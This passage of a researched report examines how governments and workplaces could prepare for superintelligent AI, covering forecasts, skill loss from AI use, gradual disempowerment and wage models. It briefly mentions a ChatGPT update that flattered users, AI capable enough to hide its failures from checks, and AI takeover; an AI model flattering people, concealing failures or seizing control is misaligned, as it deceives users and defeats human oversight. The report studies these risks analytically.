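3. Some preparations take years, and some become impossible later.
4. Clear warning may come too late to begin then.
5. So preparation should start now, while AI is still mostly a tool.

This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author puts it in quite this form. The closest version is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research institute Forethought. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50% and think one could easily start by 2035. They expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They also give the fullest defence of the third and fourth premises.

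Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, accepts the first two premises. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", and he expected quality of life to improve enormously and whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he thinks people can adapt to almost anything, and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He suggests solving alignment first, which means making AI reliably act on what people really want over the long term. Society would then concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be too late to spread access by then, because whoever controls superintelligence will have little reason to share it.

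OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic", yet predicts that daily life will "still feel surprisingly constant". At a later event about its plans for superintelligence, OpenAI explained why it thought the public debate needed to begin now. The AI Futures Project's forecasters see greater danger, and their *AI 2040* repeats their earlier prediction that the race to build superintelligence will end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

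Altman and OpenAI mention the calm of daily life partly to reassure people, but that calm also supports the fourth premise. OpenAI recalls that the world changed little when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades. Altman writes that wonders soon become routine. An earlier post on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, argued that superintelligence "is certainly here" although the world remains much the same. If people get used to each advance this quickly, anyone who waits for life to feel different before preparing may wait too long.

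MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. This is a different measure, but it suggests that AI could reach such a trigger while most offices look much as they did before.

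Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now, without "waiting for another warning shot" (a disaster that might persuade them to act). The five steps give governments a reason to begin preparing, but they fall well short of supporting a ban. Justifying a ban also requires showing that it is better than the other things governments could do.

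### What can be left to later AI?

A sceptic might reply that only alignment needs work now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, paying more people to search for drugs by hand will help only until it does. To find the problems that can't wait, they ask three questions.

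First, some problems may arise before AI can help to solve them. A political leader or company head might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country. More capable AI could not easily restore the balance of power later, because the same person would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power.

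Second, will an opportunity to deal with the problem close early? It might, partly because early rules tend to last. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by about 2027. Rules about asteroid mining could therefore shape how countries divide far larger resources later.

Another reason is that institutions and people do not speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month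 after the trial results came out. AI that could analyse the results in a minute would not have shortened the notice period. Holding elections, negotiating treaties and training officials take much longer.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning, and the winner will control everything. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because racing offers the same share on average but an 80% chance of getting nothing. If it had already won, though, honouring the deal would mean giving up 80% of what it controlled for nothing in return. The countries therefore have to agree beforehand, and the deal has to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope AI could help.

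The third question is whether work today could change when AI help arrives, what that help is like, or who gets it. Rules often prevent officials who handle sensitive information from using the best public models. If changing those rules takes two years, a government could have excellent AI advice available and be unable to use it in a crisis. How the AI gives advice matters too, since one that flatters a president could do more harm than one that argues back.

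By this test, society can leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because that technology will probably arrive after AI is capable enough to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still have a few people study it now, in case it affects other problems.

A reader commenting on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the paper assumes people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has shown. If they can't, the test is too generous, because there will be no trustworthy AI to take over any of the problems. Many of the paper's proposals, such as fair access to superintelligent advice, would then achieve little. The first priority would be to keep people from building superintelligence until they could control it, and this work would also have to begin early.

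### How much does waiting cost?

Suppose a government plans a four-year programme to train AI specialists for its ministries. It uses the Metaculus forecast from February 2026, which gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033, according to 80,000 Hours.

If the programme starts at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2030. The chance that AGI arrives before then is about 31%, assuming the probability rises evenly from 25% at the end of 2029 to 50% at the end of 2033. If the government waits three years, the programme finishes at the end of 2033 and the chance rises to 50%, an increase of 19 percentage points.

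The table repeats the calculation with other forecasts, from the shortest timeline to the longest.

| Forecast | Too late if work starts at the end of 2026 | Too late if work starts at the end of 2029 | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 79% | 91% | 12 points |
| Metaculus, later in 2026 | 51% | 63% | 12 points |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 31% | 50% | 19 points |
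| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | 6% | 11% | 5 points |

The first and last rows need extra assumptions. The first row starts from 50%, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. It then assumes a 25% chance in each later year if the AI has not yet arrived. The last row uses dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. It spreads this chance evenly over the 13 years from 2027, which probably overstates the chance in the early years. The second row uses the last full set of quartiles from Metaculus. The Metaculus median has since moved about seven months earlier, which would raise both figures a little.

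Waiting does the most harm under the February forecast, which falls between the shortest and longest timelines. A four-year programme will probably finish too late on the shortest timeline whenever it starts, and will probably finish in time on the longest even after a delay.

People who expect superintelligence very soon should therefore favour quick measures. Under the assumptions in the first row, a one-year project that starts now has a 50% chance of finishing too late. Starting it three years from now raises that chance by 29 points to 79%, a far larger increase than for the four-year programme.

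None of the forecasts in the table is for superintelligence itself, so if it arrives years after these milestones, there will be more time to prepare. But some of the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, including an AI-assisted seizure of power, could arise before superintelligence does. The calculation also counts a programme that finishes late as a complete failure, although half-trained specialists would be better than none.

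Waiting has benefits too. Suppose the programme costs $10 million and a three-year delay would save $4 million on average, because the government might find that it needs a cheaper programme or none at all. On the February forecast, starting now is worthwhile if finishing in time is worth more than about $21 million ($4 million divided by 0.19). On the experts' forecast, finishing in time has to be worth more than $80 million. Estimates of that worth should allow for the chance that the training makes no difference. Even $80 million is modest for a large country, so its government could reasonably start now without expecting AGI soon.

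### Objections to starting early

Some critics think there is nothing to prepare for. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. He thinks they would need many key technical advances, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old idea that lets people avoid the technical details. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. This makes his dismissal harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence.

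Newport could still be right, but the argument for preparing holds as long as there is a real chance that he is wrong. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode, where the lack of a consensus would not be a good reason to ignore the danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, makes a similar point in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*. He says that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic, "we'd put some time into planning for it". These comparisons support doing something, but they don't show how much a government should spend.

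Early plans may also fit the wrong technology. In 2019 the best language models were barely coherent, and a regulator then would have struggled to write useful rules for the agents of 2026. This objection is stronger because early rules can last, and a bad rule about space or weapons could survive for 60 years as easily as a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as making rules temporary or having them take effect only after a stated event. They also prefer measures that would help in many futures, such as better decision-making in government.

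Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar strategy from the research organisation RAND. RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. But a government with such a plan may put off choosing for so long that it loses its best options, such as an agreement to share power, which has to be made before there is a clear winner.

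Planning for superintelligence also competes with work on harms that AI causes today. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher whom Barfield quotes, is far more worried about discrimination by existing systems. He suspects that some company leaders describe AI as dangerous so that everyone will depend on them to control it.

Work to prepare for superintelligence can often reduce the harms of today's AI too. OpenAI says that AI will need something like the field of cybersecurity, with its monitoring systems, standards and emergency teams, whether progress is ordinary or unprecedented. Security of this kind would help against today's criminals as well as more capable AI. But the two kinds of work overlap only partly. Rules for settling other solar systems, for example, would not help someone whom a biased system has refused a loan. The same OpenAI statement says that almost all uses of today's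 AI should face minimal additional regulation, which gives critics some reason to fear that concern about the future will displace action on present harms.

Alarm about superintelligence could bring it sooner, because a government that thinks the first country to build it will dominate the others has a reason to hurry. RAND's strategy aims to ensure humanity's survival but also to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage", and a rival government could easily see the second aim as a reason to race. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner might help, by spreading the change over a longer period and making its fastest stage slower. An AI company could use that suggestion to justify going faster.

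Companies are already competing to build more capable AI systems, so keeping quiet about the dangers of superintelligence would not stop the race. The AI Futures Project cites those dangers to argue that, instead of racing, countries should delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. A warning could lead governments to race or to negotiate, probably depending on whether they think the winner could control what it built. Advocates of early preparation therefore have to be careful about how they argue for it.

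The case for preparation does not depend on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, because a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is not tiny and the training programme was worth starting without assigning a value to human survival. If it did, it would face a serious objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, which is that such probabilities can seem to justify anything. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion lives saves eight lives on average, and someone can make that number as large as they like by imagining more people in the future.

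The objection is stronger against drastic measures. If superintelligence might cure most diseases, a long delay could lead to many deaths it would have prevented, so both delaying and going ahead could have enormous consequences. Multiplying the worst outcome by a guessed probability can't settle whether to delay superintelligence until 2040. People also have to estimate how likely the delay is to prevent disaster and what the world would lose in the meantime.

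The case for preparing early depends much less on the forecast when the measures are cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a company that promises to add safeguards if tests show that its AI has a specified dangerous ability. If the ability never appears, the company has paid for little more than the tests. They compare early preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before there is any sign of a fire.

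### Does the case depend on an intelligence explosion?

Noah Smith thinks people worried about AI safety are focusing on the wrong question. In November 2026, he wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether to slow AI down before it caused an intelligence explosion. He had earlier remarked that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. That suggests one reason for his view, since society would have to deal with extremely capable AI even if it arrived gradually.

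This criticism doesn't undermine the five-step argument, which doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's version also relies on an explosion less than their paper's title suggests. They calculate that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, it could come to contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers. Within a decade it could then add the equivalent of another million times as many researchers. The calculation extends trends from early 2025 a long way, but it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

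Gradual progress would weaken the fourth premise, because governments would have more years of warning and more chances to correct mistakes. It would help less with opportunities that disappear early. For example, countries might see who was winning long before anyone reached superintelligence, and the leader would then have less reason to share power.

Narayanan also doubts that an explosion is close, but he disagrees with Smith about what to focus on. In his September note, Narayanan argued that more capable AI need not make people less safe as long as they check it at enough points and invest enough in understanding and controlling it. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those checks, so he thinks regulating it is more important and practical than regulating superintelligence. A law that kept people involved in AI research would address his main concern. But if Smith is right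 about 2040, AI could become just as powerful under that law, and society would still have to prepare for it.

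## Does using AI for routine work help or hinder preparation?

Using AI for routine work helps people prepare if they learn how it fails and keep the skills to check it. The experiments so far suggest that many people won't keep those skills by default, because handing over a task is quicker than learning from it. Revenue from ordinary use also funds the development of more capable AI, which shortens the time left to prepare.

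### The case for learning by use

AI companies have long argued for releasing AI in steps. OpenAI argued in a 2023 statement on planning for AGI that each release gives people and governments time to see what AI can do and adjust to it, and lets the company correct mistakes while the stakes are low. The alternative is to develop AI in private for years and then release something far more capable than anyone outside the company has used.

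Releasing AI in steps has exposed failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company's own tests had missed the problem, but users noticed within days and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Other failures stay hidden while people use the system every day. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could tell how badly the model was doing overall. For people to learn about AI from using it, somebody has to collect the results.

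Some failures may also appear only in AI that is capable enough to hide them, so years of AI processing invoices without trouble would be weak evidence that superintelligence is safe. Companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, so the public is always learning about an older system.

AI can free up time and money for preparation. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44%. It also raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, without increasing the number diagnosed between screenings. A hospital could use the hours it saves for training, but it isn't required to.

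Institutions also need practice before AI can help them with harder problems. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why access helped so little, but the doctors may not have known when to trust the model. A government that first turned to AI for policy advice in a crisis could have the same trouble. Officials who already used it for routine summaries would at least have approved access and some experience of its mistakes.

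The benefits for defence and safety research are uneven. AI has found thousands of software flaws that defenders can now fix, but this autumn METR's staff judged that even the best model's designs for AI evaluations were only borderline acceptable.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible bowel growths on the screen, and doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each.

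AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani says that the total number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

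A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in detection rates. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last stages.

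The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their results without it got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The Polish doctors may simply have got used to waiting for the markers. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

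Learners have more at stake because they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check AI's code. The AI group was only about two minutes faster on the tasks, which could be chance. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research, gives the drop as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

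Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| What the programmer did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked AI one or two questions, then eventually let it write all the code | 22 minutes | 35% |
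| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |

Each row covers only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

A school experiment gives better evidence that AI's effect on learning depends on how it helps, because the researchers assigned the tools. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 mathematics students either a tool like ordinary ChatGPT, a tutor that offered teacher-designed hints, or no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary tool and 127% higher with the tutor than with no AI. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary one did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented that loss.

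*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after about 15 minutes of using AI. In the first experiment with fractions, people who had just lost access to AI solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly during practice, and AI had helped weaker people in its group to pass. With fairer selection, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The test came straight after practice, so the results don't establish whether the loss lasts.

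Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading, and most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses this result alongside the others and includes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

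Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay. Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers would not be penalized, and Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Ordinary jobs are usually closer to the programmers' situation, since employers pay for finished work and seldom for what workers learn from doing it. So the discouraging results are probably the better guide to routine work.

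Records from outside the laboratory also suggest that people often take the shortcut. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses almost three years of data from a commercial mathematics platform to compare problems that AI can easily answer with others. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes the same kind of comparison, in which the average time high school students spent on a word problem fell by 31% from early 2023 to near the end of 2025, while time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. Some students spent only seconds on each word problem.

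### Why checking becomes a formality

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is hard to supervise capable machines in factories, power plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for faults and step in when they occur. Without that routine work, operators get out of practice. They also need more skill than before, because faults call for unusual actions.

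Watching a machine is hard in itself. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

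Medical experiments show that wrong advice can easily mislead trained people. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than hospitals would see, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

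Training doesn't remove the problem. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received faulty advice still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In a separate experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when it came from a human expert as when it came from AI, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to AI.

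More reliable AI can improve results even as it makes human reviewers less careful. Suppose AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 contracts and an alert reviewer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A better model makes only ten mistakes, but the reviewer has grown bored and catches four, leaving six. The firm is better off until the AI fails in a new way and the firm has to rely on a less careful reviewer to notice.

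### Fewer beginners and more money for AI

Bainbridge observed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and worried that later generations would not have those skills. Office work could lose skills in the same way, because firms are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. If it takes ten years to become an expert, a firm that stops hiring beginners in 2026 will notice the shortage around 2036. The shortage matters most if superintelligence comes late or never, because society will then need those experts. If superintelligence comes very soon, careless checking of AI's work is the more urgent problem, since it can develop within months.

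Ordinary use also finances the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on their models supplies a millionth of that, so if it gave up AI, it would lose a useful tool without delaying progress. The combined spending of millions of users does matter, because it pays for chips and researchers and attracts more investment. Some of it also pays for safety research, but the companies publish too little to show whether that outweighs the faster progress.

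Society can't treat the period when AI does routine work as a pause in which to prepare, because as today's AI becomes more useful, its successors may arrive sooner. Being used to AI as a helpful office tool makes this easier to overlook.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling.

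1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems need their work.
3. As AI replaces human work and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
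5. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or change the outcome, even to meet their basic needs.

Coffee illustrates the second step. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and customers can pay mainly because they have jobs too. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

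Each decision to hand work to AI can be sensible on its own. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may beat one that waits for a manager to decide, so the second firm does the same. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves people less able to do the work and makes replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if each AI did what its owner wanted, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

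Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out politics. The feedback in the argument always makes matters worse, which assumes that people won't organise against losing their influence. He expects movements, counter-movements and countries that take different paths. Expecting powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

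He is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth, but resistance might still fail. Strikes pressure employers only while employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken opposition. Much therefore depends on whether people act while the economy still needs their work. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would be an early warning. People might still live comfortably if they owned shares in AI or received public payments, but they could have little say in what the economy was for.

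### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) raises a similar worry by comparing AI with oil. Some governments with large oil revenues don't depend on taxing their citizens, and their people often live worse than people in countries with more varied economies. Economists call this the resource curse.

The argument starts from the reasons governments and companies have to invest in people. If a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, and the child grows up to pay $150,000 more in tax than they otherwise would, the spending pays for itself. If AI takes over the work and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the government loses $80,000 and needs some other reason to educate people. It can collect its revenue from the companies that run the AI instead. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago quotes Laine's premise that AI of this kind "reduces the incentives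 for society to care about humans". Gradual disempowerment involves society as a whole drifting away from people's interests, while the intelligence curse concerns what powerful people and institutions would gain by neglecting everyone else.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the money for its citizens. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011, from records going back to 1800, that dependence on oil and minerals does not generally promote dictatorship. Voters can also insist on good schools whether or not schools raise revenue. These examples give a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before the money arrives. But even oil states need people to run their armies and offices, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need them.

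AI may also be less profitable than oil. Only some countries have oil, but several companies can sell similar AI models, and competition between them could pass most of the gains to customers. AI would be most like oil if a few companies or governments controlled the most capable systems.

Some critics think both arguments address the wrong stage, since AI that could replace nearly all workers might escape human control before it replaced them. That would make controlling AI more urgent, but the problem of incentives would remain if people did keep control.

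### How to keep the skills

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical. An office could similarly do a share of its ordinary work without AI. The clerk from earlier answers a query in ten minutes alone and in five with AI. Doing one query in ten alone would raise the average to five and a half minutes, so the firm would keep 90% of the time it saved. Rotating this work would keep a whole team in practice instead of one specialist, though none of these experiments tested rotation.

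Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies for rare emergencies, because operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Beginners also need protected time. In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, nearly 82% wanted every programme to offer experience with AI detection, but most thought it should start in the second year or later. The Norwegian results give little support for waiting, because less experienced doctors found more growths with AI and showed no measurable loss afterwards. For work that a beginner could hand over completely, such as writing code, an assistant that gives hints before answers looks more promising.

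Tests without AI can show who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached the rosters of two major contests. The pattern fits the idea that qualifying on unaided skill selects people who use AI to learn, although those people may have been more motivated from the start. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI and how often they overrule it. He also favours doctors forming their own view before they see the AI's answer.

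Some decisions should stay with people, or at least be made slowly enough for people to follow. Bainbridge argued that if a plant's operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them at a speed and by a method the operators can understand, even if that is less efficient. If a fault would cause damage within seconds, people can't step in in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If it can't be, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. By the same reasoning, an office might let AI sort its invoices but require a person to approve any payment the office couldn't recover.

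Limits like these are hard for one firm to keep if its competitors hand more work to AI and finish faster. Hospitals and law firms have some protection, because professional rules bind their rivals too. A software company that insists on careful human review may lose customers to one that doesn't.

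## How could workers and public finances be prepared?

While employers still need most people, governments can help workers change jobs and support them in between. If AI comes to do nearly all work, people will need an income that doesn't depend on a job, and governments will need revenue that doesn't depend on wages. Measures for that situation are more expensive, and hardly any are law.

### When does automation raise wages?

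Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. It also pushes wages down by moving displaced workers into those tasks, which makes workers less scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines both effects in one model. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, people can do any task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time.

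For one of the cases they consider, the model reduces to two short equations:

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

w = (Y × (1 − a))²

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery per worker, Y is output per worker and w is the wage. The table uses K = 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
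| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks, then falls as workers crowd into the few that are left. (Above 91%, workers go back to sharing tasks with machines, the equations no longer apply, and the wage stays at 1.)

Investment can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 units of machinery per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because the remaining human tasks would be the bottleneck in a much larger economy. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. But if machines can do every task, the wage drops to 1 however much machinery there is.

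In the long run, wages depend on whether some tasks will always be too hard for machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep rising if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so that some tasks are always left. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

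If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals, investment eventually stalls and wages fall, even when machines can't do every task. But a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even after machines could do them.

### What if AI can do all valuable work?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power. A worker is then worth as much as the computing power needed to do their work. If running an AI that does an accountant's job costs $40,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay an accountant more than that.

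Restrepo expects AI to take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. Some other work, such as live performance, might stay with people because computing power is more useful elsewhere, but pay for that work would face the same limit. The economy would then grow as fast as its computing power while wages stayed flat, so labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

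Restrepo's more hopeful result is that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn what they used to. He assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but workers who left would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, thinks this competition would do limited harm because AI would help expand the supply of both.

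The two papers seem to disagree about whether wages collapse because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power. In the table above, the wage under full automation also equals the wage with no automation, but someone who had been earning 4.7 would still earn less. Restrepo's result is also about total wages, so many individuals could lose.

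How suddenly workers lose pay depends on what limits AI. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. But a new method could cut the pay of a whole occupation at once if chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the differences between Korinek and Suh's scenarios that policy must be able to adapt as events unfold.

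### Helping people change jobs

Retraining is the most familiar proposal. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter courses linked to particular employers and industries. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such courses and found that they raised earnings by anywhere from just over a tenth to more than a third. WorkAdvance, one of the programmes they reviewed, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 a person.

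The courses screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so they might help other people less. It is also hard to know what to train people for. A bookkeeper who spends a year becoming a paralegal may find that AI already does that work. Short courses limit the loss from a wrong guess, and employers who are currently hiring know more about demand than a ministry does.

Wage insurance helps people who can find only a lower-paid job. An American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Congress let the scheme lapse for newly laid-off workers in 2022.

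Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner and pays for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. Evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging. Employers might also offer lower pay if they know the government will top it up, though the cap and time limit leave them little room to do so.

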